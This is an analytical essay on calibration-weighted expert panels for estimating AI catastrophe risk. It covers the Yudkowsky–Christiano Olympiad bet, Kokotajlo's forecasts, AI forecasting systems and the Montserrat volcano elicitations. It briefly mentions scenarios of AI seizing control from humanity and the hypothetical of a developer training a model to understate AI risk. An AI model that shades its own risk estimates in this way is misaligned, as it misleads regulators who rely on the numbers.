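Group surveys can't show how individual risk theorists would do under calibration weighting, but a few prominent people who expect severe harm from AI have made predictions that others can now check, and some of them have done well. This is some evidence against what many people assume, which is that risk theorists would lose influence because they make dramatic predictions and most dramatic predictions fail.

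### The Olympiad question

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop the argument that AI might kill everyone, expected AI progress to be abrupt, while Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected it to be smoother. They found a disagreement about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

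Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given at least 16 percent, but for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, a few months after the last contest. After emailing him, Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16 percent.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced experimental models that had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). A commenter on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

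A reader who had trusted the two men equally can work out how far to shift by comparing the probabilities they gave to each outcome:

If an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour

If no AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.1 in Christiano's favour

The medal therefore moves the reader's trust from 50–50 to 67–33 in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano called this one bit of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds, and said he would have earned about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won. Yudkowsky would have lost little in that case because he also thought a gold medal unlikely, giving 84 percent to no AI winning one.

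Even a factor of two may be too much. Christiano first wrote that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own in a mixture of experts. After a commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05, Christiano moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question, so their answers were weak evidence about the theories behind them. If they had held the invented panel's risk estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent, a factor of two would raise the pooled risk from 10.1 to 13.4 percent, and a factor of 1.05 would raise it to 10.3 percent. At a factor of two per question, Yudkowsky would have to win about seven independent questions to reach a ratio like the 138 to 1 that seed set A produced.

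The size of the shift also depends on which of Christiano's figures is used. He explained on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had said less than 4 percent earlier in the conversation, before he looked at actual problems and medal cutoffs. On that figure, he would have lost by a factor of at least four. A commenter on his post who gave 30 percent, and could offer no reason beyond intuition, beat both men. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, at 2.3 percent, did worse than any of them.

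Christiano wrote in advance that the Olympiad question would test little of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The two men were also optimistic about similar methods. Luck mattered too, because some Olympiads are easier for machines than others. Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything any system had solved. Christiano had given only a 4 percent chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that, so the forecast can't be used to rank them.

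The result could still affect a risk estimate without changing anybody's weight. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. A panel could account for this by asking him for a new estimate.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has made bolder predictions, and several of the early ones failed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

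Two of his six examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other four are matters of judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could then improve itself. Progress since then has required enormous computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the argument. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, had relied on a weak argument from the mathematics of rational choice, and had never publicly taken these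 mistakes into account.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. In later reflections on the post, he conceded that he had used the first examples that came to mind, that they were quite plausibly a biased sample, and that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer. He said he might drop the example about rational choice. But he still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he found the nanotechnology forecast strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current forecast about AI.

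That similarity justifies some caution. Someone who once wrongly expected an emerging technology to kill everyone within about a decade has shown that he can reach such a conclusion on inadequate grounds. But two failures from his early twenties, which a critic selected because they were failures, cannot show how often he is wrong.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that people with original ideas end up with mixed records, and that those without a mixed record have mostly avoided making large claims. He also thought that scoring beliefs favours people who report an average of others' views over people who report their own reasoning, and that if everybody defers to those who report the average, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true,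 since people can be early because they are too confident. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the most reliable judge of it today.

Both sides agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but they drew different conclusions. Ngo wanted to correct Yudkowsky's confidence, for example by treating his 90 percent as 45 percent, and then give the corrected view substantial weight. The classical model lowers an overconfident expert's weight without correcting the stated numbers, so the expert's ideas have less influence on the panel's result, as does the exaggerated confidence.

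Ngo's approach suits someone deciding which arguments to study. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, pointed out that people who have to act now need the probabilities. If AI is 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone, work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, but if the figure is below 50 percent, that work keeps more than half its value. Regulators are in much the same position as the people Shah describes.

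It is also unclear from the exchange what estimate Yudkowsky would give a panel. Shah had heard 99.99 percent second-hand. Ngo thought this figure excluded what Yudkowsky calls miracles, including the possibility that Yudkowsky's claims are too pessimistic, and guessed that his overall estimate was around 95 percent. An analyst would have to ask Yudkowsky for his estimate before giving him any weight.

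### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has a much better reputation as a forecaster. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which described how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. He now leads the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* ends with superhuman systems capable of taking control from humanity.

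In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 statements from the 2021 scenario about 2022 to 2024, and counted 19 as fully correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. (The post's totals row gives 8 and 6 for the last two categories, but the yearly counts add up to 9 and 7.) The share fully correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, though some statements, such as one that hype was building, could hardly be scored any other way. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, who did not check them all.

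Kokotajlo reviewed his earlier predictions with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted that developers would get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves and by having several agents check one another's work. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps, but he now thinks this was probably wrong. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories. He said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

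The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Lifland and his colleagues estimate that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion for the leading company. Scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 percent.

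The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first so that computing power, the subject of seven of their 15 predictions, would not dominate. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, progress was at either 104 or 66 percent of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error, or a corrected one. They marked themselves down on how much AI speeds up AI research largely because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, after a trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

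The authors graded their own work, but they published unfavourable results and also reported that their timelines had lengthened during 2025. Kokotajlo has made errors in both directions. The outside grader thought the 2021 scenario underestimated capabilities, and Kokotajlo says he underestimated how many people would use chatbots, but at least half of AI 2027's measurable predictions were too fast. An organiser who adjusted Kokotajlo's later forecasts to correct for his earlier underestimates would have made them worse.

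The AI Digest survey provides better evidence, since the AI Futures Project's staff answered the same questions as hundreds of other people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench and on public concern about technology, where the median forecast was far off. All three did worst on a benchmark where they overestimated progress.

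Three people chosen at random would all finish in the top tenth only about one time in a thousand. But these three work together and probably share many assumptions, the survey had few questions, and the list covers only staff who agreed to be named. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who take extreme scenarios seriously must be poor at ordinary forecasting. Calibration weighting on that survey might well have given some of them more influence than most other respondents.

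### Generalists who are more worried

An organiser who preferred generalists would still have to decide which ones. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with an excellent record on questions about many subjects. The blogger Scott Alexander singled out Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus for doing particularly well in two successive years of his prediction contest. Both have given higher estimates of catastrophic AI risk than the average superforecaster. A panel's pooled estimate will therefore be lower if its generalists are the tournament's superforecasters than if they are Samotsvety's members. A test of general forecasting skill may not distinguish the two groups, because both would pass.

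One possible explanation is that strong forecasters become more worried once they study AI closely. Another is that people who were already worried may be more likely to join these groups, in which case their high estimates are not a result of their skill. Samotsvety has close ties to the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, and Alexander's contest attracts readers of a blog that often discusses AI risk. The comparison also rests on very few groups. The person who first pointed it out held a relatively high estimate too, and warned that this might be why they had noticed it.

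The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gives some support to the selection explanation. Its sceptics, most of them superforecasters, studied the subject for weeks and hardly raised their estimates. But the institute had recruited them because they were sceptical, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. A better test would be to recruit accurate forecasters with no particular interest in AI, pay a random half to study it, and then compare the two halves' estimates.

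### Why nobody can turn these records into weights

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post criticising Yudkowsky, proposes four conditions for a forecasting record. The forecaster must register predictions in advance, word them clearly enough for people to agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Most of the records described above fail at least one condition. Weighting also requires the other panel members to have answered the same questions, and few people did.

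| Record | Who chose the predictions | Who graded them | Others who answered the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | Christiano and Yudkowsky | A prediction market, with Christiano's agreement | Commenters and market traders |
| Yudkowsky's early predictions | Garfinkel, from Yudkowsky's old writing | Garfinkel | None |
| The 2021 scenario | Kokotajlo wrote them; an outside reader picked them out | The same outside reader | None |
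| AI 2027 | Its authors | Its authors | None |
| AI Digest survey | The survey's organisers | Lifland decided how questions resolved | Hundreds |

Lifland helped with three of the five gradings. He took sensible precautions, including keeping his own survey forecasts anonymous, and nothing suggests that he favoured his colleagues. But a small circle of people produced much of this evidence, so an organiser could not treat the gradings as fully independent.

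Readers are also more likely to hear about scenarios that came true. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents the later scenario, Alexander says of the 2021 one, "He got it all right", then lists several things Kokotajlo got wrong. If a hundred people had each written a scenario with 35 checkable statements, and each statement had a 40 percent chance of being fully correct, about six of the hundred would have matched or beaten Kokotajlo's 19 by luck alone. Errors within a scenario tend to occur together, which would make lucky successes even more common.

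But Kokotajlo told Collier that people rarely write such detailed scenarios. If only a handful existed in 2021, choosing the best one explains much less of its accuracy, though nobody has counted them. Garfinkel's list has the opposite selection bias, since he was looking for failures. An admirer and a critic could each compile an accurate list of the same person's predictions and reach opposite conclusions, so an organiser would need all of the predictions, including the forgettable ones.

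Numerical forecasts made in advance are easier to use. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra publishes hers with probabilities or ranges on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. For 2025 she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and predicted little more than half of AI companies' actual combined revenue. For 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of mastering by the end of the year and five harder ones at about 20 percent. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she began to grade these forecasts with help from two AI models. An organiser could use them to check her calibration, but could compare her with other people only if they answered the same ten questions.

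### Theories that make few early predictions

Risk theorists' more basic objection to being scored on near-term questions is that their theory may make few distinctive predictions until very capable systems exist. Cotra complains that some people expect so-called doomers to predict imminent disaster and treat the whole concern as fake if none arrives. She gave a 0.5 percent chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI by the end of 2026, and a 10 percent chance of nearly full automation of AI research. If neither happens, the weight of someone who had ruled both out would rise relative to hers by factors of only 1.005 and 1.11.

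Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty. They looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could bet about them, but found no clear-cut disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky felt that Christiano was the one making unusual predictions, such as the world economy doubling within four years while people were still in charge. Christiano then offered a bet, giving a 25 percent chance that economic growth would exceed 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win it early unless the world seemed about to end.

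The usual reply is that forecasters earn no credit unless they make predictions that could turn out wrong. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares a forecaster who makes no such predictions to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, insists that nobody can predict its timing, and claims credit whenever the market falls. Rapid AI progress doesn't confirm the theorist's view if the sceptic expected it too. Nor can the sceptic treat the absence of a catastrophe as a refutation if the theorist didn't expect one so soon.

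This reply is sound, but it leaves the theory no more or less plausible than before, and many theorists also make claims that the near future can test. For example, Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a small team could succeed with little computing power, and that claim has fared badly. AI 2027 makes many more testable claims. It predicts that the leading company will earn $55 billion a year and be valued at $2.5 trillion in 2026, and that AI will take over all programming work in 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. Yet it also predicts that even at the end of 2026 it will be difficult to be highly confident whether AI will begin taking over programming the following year.

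## AI forecasting systems as members of the panel

The forecasters compared so far are all people, but an organiser could also put AI systems on the panel. A typical AI forecasting system is one or more language models inside a program that has them search for evidence, answer smaller questions and combine several estimates into one probability. By autumn 2026 the best of these systems were about as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. The classical model uses only a forecaster's percentiles and the correct answers, so it would score an AI system the same way it scores a person. If the organiser tested the panel on ordinary short-range questions, AI systems might therefore receive much of the weight.

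### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, and half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent.

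The people and the systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts all scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that, for market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecast's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, and Cassi averaged −0.0220, which put it ahead on this type of question. But the 95 percent confidence intervals largely overlap, at −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi, and the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

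In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer cup. A bot did win, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that others came second and fifth. A hobbyist had built the winner in under 150 hours. Luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the AI companies, compares such contests to exhibition matches, though they helped change his mind about whether AI was close to human performance.

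### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which it published in April 2026, objects that people were citing a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three of them had fallen below by April. On market questions, the superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight.

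The July results answer both points, since they come from the main leaderboard, which includes market questions, and Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on those questions by the end of June. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* then objected that the AI systems were competing against two-year-old forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated them. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's chief executive called for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, starting time and information.

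Metaculus had already run something close to this. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots' average score relative to the Pros was −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the correct answer 50 percent, a bot would score −1.25 by giving it 49.4 percent. The previous year's score of −20 corresponds to 40.9 percent. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

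The Metaculus results make it hard to attribute the AI systems' success entirely to an outdated human baseline. They don't settle the matter for Good Judgment, which points out that Metaculus Pros are not its superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but the objection about teamwork will remain if the superforecasters again work alone.

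### Forecasts that start from a market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, and some language models just repeat it. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw the price from ten days earlier. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying that older price.

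Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each passed the test when Dominus considered it alone. Considering them separately is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is some evidence that the best system adds information of its own, but the results for ordinary language models were much weaker. Without the market price, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50 percent. With the price, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying it.

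An organiser studying AI risk should therefore leave market prices out of the seed questions. No market offers a reliable price for an AI catastrophe by 2100, so a system that does well by adjusting market prices would gain weight for a skill it couldn't use on the target question.

### A sharp case of the transfer problem

AI systems earned their forecasting reputation on large numbers of questions that resolve within months. A regulator usually needs an answer to a conditional question, such as how much a licensing law would reduce the chance of a disaster. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers, who were preparing a new test, thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

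An accurate conditional forecast can still be a poor guide to policy. For example, if governments tend to pass strict AI laws after accidents, accidents might be more common in countries with such laws. A system could predict that pattern without correctly estimating the laws' effect. The institute is studying causal forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. This should show whether a system can distinguish causes from correlations in a world with known rules, but success would be only preliminary evidence that it can do so for AI policy.

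Like human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reported that in early summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A few months later, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Asking a system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't seem to help. The institute's researchers said the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

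Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasting systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent. His movement is putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he concluded that AI systems were probably not reliable on this question. He admitted that this was "a bad look". He may well be right, but an opponent of the treaty could cite the systems' record and accept the same numbers. An organiser can avoid this problem by stating which questions the weights apply to before seeing any answers.

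### Language models in the place of experts

Two experiments come closer to what a weighted panel would do. The exam-question study, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, based each LLM's weight on how much probability it gave to the correct answers, a simpler rule than the full classical model. With seven LLMs of mixed quality, weighting raised accuracy on the harder exam from 83.8 to 87.8 percent. The best single LLM scored 88.0 percent, so weighting mostly made up for including weaker ones. The combination made fewer confident errors than the best LLM, 1.8 percent against 3.3 percent.

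The same paper added five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Equal weighting then got 67 percent of economics questions right, weights based on all subjects got 85 percent, and weights based only on economics questions got 89 percent. The organiser could correct for the faulty experts because they had economics questions with known answers. An AI forecasting system with a similar fault on AI catastrophe could pass every available test.

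In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models in place of human experts to estimate risks. They gave five copies of a model different professional roles, had them answer separately, showed them a summary of the arguments and let them revise their answers. To test the method, they asked for quantities with known values, such as how often a given AI agent succeeds at cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models' estimates were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, but the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test. If these were 90 percent ranges, the classical model would heavily penalize the worst result.

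Where the true values were unknown, the models' estimates were compared with those of human experts. On the chance of criminals developing malware with AI help, one model differed from a human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse on questions further from the evidence. Both models' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median, and for 2300 the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts only as supporting evidence, since experts can be wrong too. Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is more like the distant sea-level questions than the cybersecurity tests.

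### Interests, shared errors and responsibility

AI developers have a financial interest in how dangerous regulators think AI systems are. xAI and Google DeepMind have systems near the top of ForecastBench, and independent forecasting companies mostly build on models from the same few developers. Metaculus uses donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to help pay the running costs of bots in its tournaments. None of this shows that anyone has biased a forecast. But a developer could train a model to give low estimates of AI risk without affecting its accuracy on elections or oil prices, and the economics experiment suggests that a good general score could easily hide the change. Engineers at AI companies have conflicts of interest too, but a bias in a popular model could affect many panel members rather than one.

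The models' errors also overlap. The ten best-performing bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Suppose ten people and one AI system have equal scores, which gives the system 9 percent of the weight. If nine more systems built on the same model join with the same score, AI will hold half the weight, although the new systems may add almost no new information. Assigning the copies different roles is a poor remedy. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by only 0.5 points after discussion, compared with 4.4 points for the same role on different models. An organiser could instead limit the total weight given to each underlying model.

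Nobody is accountable for an AI system's estimate in the way a human expert is accountable for their own. A legislator can ask an expert about an earlier mistake or an undisclosed payment, and the expert's reputation suffers if the answer is poor. A system can produce reasons on request, but it has no career to lose, and its developer may replace it before the hearing. The weight might also be based on tests of a version that no longer exists, since companies keep changing their systems. An agency could freeze the version it tested and name an official to defend the estimate. That official would be responsible for using the estimate but might be unable to explain how the system arrived at it.

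### Testing on thousands of seeds

The best argument for including AI systems is that organisers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test people. Some entries on ForecastBench have answered around 3,000 market questions. An organiser could score one system on a thousand questions about benchmarks and revenue, like the invented panel's set A, and on another thousand about accidents and employment, like set B, and publish both results. Developers can also test a system on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time, and rerun it as often as they like, provided the model didn't learn the outcomes in training.

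Reruns can expose faults in the questions as well. When the models gave strangely low estimates of ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that most had multiplied the typical payment by the chance that a victim pays. After they clarified the question, one model's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. Repeating a human panel to fix one ambiguous question would usually cost too much.

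The classical model would need adjusting to make use of so many seeds. Suppose a system's 90 percent ranges contain the truth 86 percent of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below. Its calibration score would be 0.66 after 100 questions but 0.001 after 1,000, because small faults are easier to detect in a longer test. A person with the same fault would get more than 500 times as much weight after answering only 100 questions. The analyst would have to score everyone as if they had answered the same number of questions, which would lose some of the advantage of the longer test. ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions also don't provide the percentiles the model needs, though the Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions that ask for them.

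Testing a system on thousands of seeds would show fairly precisely how its accuracy changes with the subject, the time horizon and the information it receives. If it did equally well across all of these, the case for transfer would be stronger than for any human expert, because nobody can test a human so widely. But if it did well on one set of seeds and badly on another, the organiser would still have to choose between the two sets.

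## Volcano and ice-sheet panels that weighted experts by calibration

From 1995, scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used the classical model to estimate what an erupting volcano would do next, and the authorities drew on those estimates when deciding where people could live. Researchers later applied the model to the melting of the ice sheets. In both cases, calibration weighting made some experts' answers count for far more than others'.

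### From Guadeloupe to Montserrat

The idea of weighting volcanologists' judgments arose from a false alarm. In 1976, a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe showed signs that it might erupt. An eruption on nearby Martinique had killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902, and the authorities, fearing a repeat, evacuated a large population for several months. The eruption they feared never developed. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recounts that scientists quarrelled publicly with one another, journalists and politicians, and that the bitter recriminations afterwards damaged the credibility of volcanology.

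In 1994, Willy Aspinall and the risk analyst Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use the classical model in the next crisis. That crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory, started erupting after lying dormant for 400 years. The volcano takes up a third of the island, which covers 80 square kilometres. According to Aspinall and Wadge's *Risk assessment case history*, the island's population fell from about 12,000 before the eruption to just over 4,000 in 2014.

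Aspinall wanted the procedure to change how scientists behaved as well as what they advised. The scientists answered semi-confidentially, so nobody had to defend a life-or-death judgement in front of politicians. Local technicians and junior scientists, whom a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored, also took part. Aspinall contrasts this with other eruptions, where opinionated scientists who enjoyed publicity led the authorities into dangerous decisions. But private answers and a fixed formula for combining them would bring most of these benefits even if everyone had equal weight.

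### How much more the best scorers counted

The team wrote the seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks of the crisis. People had to estimate, for example, the percentage of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash) and the cost of a well-known evacuation. Aspinall says the questions tested people's reasoning about hazards rather than their scientific knowledge. Over the next decade, nearly all of the more than 70 scientists and support staff who worked on the eruption answered the same questions.

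These are weak seed questions by Hanea and Nane's standards, since they concern past facts rather than predictions and none is close to the target questions, such as whether a lava dome will collapse towards a village. Even so, when Aspinall applied the usual formula to the whole group, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest.

He shrank this ratio by lowering a setting called the power of the calibration test. A power of 0.5, for example, counts ten questions as five. The table shows Aspinall's ratios for Montserrat and how the same settings would change the pooled risk in the invented AI panel.

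| Power | Highest to lowest weight, Montserrat | Pooled AI risk, seed set A | Pooled AI risk, seed set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48,000 to 1 | 19.9% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 174 to 1 | 18.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.33 | 27 to 1 | 15.9% | 4.2% |

At the lowest setting, the choice between the two seed sets changes the AI estimate by a factor of less than four, compared with 76 at full power. Lower power therefore gives a panel some protection from its organiser's choice of questions, but it can also widen the combined ranges. This happened on Montserrat, where the ranges had to reflect the extreme values of people whom the full-power test would have given little or no weight. Aspinall considers this partly a benefit, because the wider ranges represent the group's uncertainty more cautiously.

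His main reason for the adjustment, though, is that the narrower spread is often "more tolerable to the stakeholders". He also says that the people responsible for an elicitation often doubt whether the calibration is valid for their problem, as happened on Montserrat. The theory behind the model doesn't determine whether 27 to 1 is better than 174 to 1, so someone has to choose.

A British study of erosion inside dams shows how such a choice can be made. Aspinall and a colleague weighted eleven experts, and the study's owners capped the highest weight at 100 times the lowest. The analysts then tried a stricter version, in which experts could lose all their weight as long as at least six kept some. Most results changed only modestly, because the five who lost their weight had had little influence. For one quantity, the two versions gave medians of 987 and 1,470, a small difference given that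 each version's 90 percent range covered a factor of several hundred or more. The owners chose the stricter version, partly because no single expert dominated it.

An AI panel could copy the procedure, but its members share much less theory than dam engineers do, so the result might be less stable.

### What the scientists thought of it

Aspinall concludes that all the volcanologists involved received the procedure favourably, but he also reports that some volcanologists were reluctant to use it, especially in an urgent crisis, because subjective probability was unfamiliar to them. He concedes that calibration is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in a more precisely defined field such as weather forecasting. He doesn't say how the lowest-weighted people reacted or whether they knew their scores, which is the evidence an organiser of an AI panel would most want.

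In the interview *Building on Foundations* (Nane and Hanea, 2021), Cooke explains that experts commit themselves to the combined result before they see it, which is his answer to low-weighted experts who object. They needn't believe the result themselves, but anyone who withdraws has to show which rule the analysts broke or how to improve the method. This is reasonable for experts who had a say in the questions, but less attractive to those who arrive years later, as many on Montserrat did, and have to take a test that other people wrote in a hurry.

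Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo (2012), three Cambridge researchers outside the elicitation team, give a more mixed account than Aspinall. Their paper, *The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology*, combines a worldwide survey of volcanologists with detailed research on Montserrat. Many volcanologists were open to these methods, but some had concerns like those earthquake scientists have raised about probabilistic hazard estimates.

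Aspinall published a comment on another of the group's papers. In *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall on "Social studies of volcanology"*, Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo accept that Cooke's method increases objectivity, makes it possible to trace how scientists reached an assessment, and helps hold them accountable, which matters when residents may sue. They maintain that the method is still subjective, because it relies on personal judgements and requires further judgements about how to elicit and combine them, but they don't see this as a reason to abandon it.

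*Modelling risk and risking models* (Donovan and Oppenheimer, 2015) draws on 62 interviews with residents, scientists and officials, and on fieldwork in 2008 and 2009. It reports that neither the public nor the scientists universally accepted elicitation and computer models as authoritative guides, although many saw that they were necessary. Aspinall's "all" may describe how colleagues felt about taking part, and those colleagues could still have doubted what the authorities then did with the numbers. Tadini (2022) calls Montserrat the classic successful use of elicitation in a volcanic crisis, but Aspinall is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check.

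### From the numbers to the evacuations

The scientists gave advice but didn't order evacuations. From 1996, the governor could order them, in consultation with the local government. In the early months, the panel's probabilities went into a branching diagram of what the volcano might do next. The public version left out the uncertainty around each probability because the team thought it would confuse people. Most residents therefore didn't see the uncertainty estimates, although experts get more weight in the classical model for getting these estimates right.

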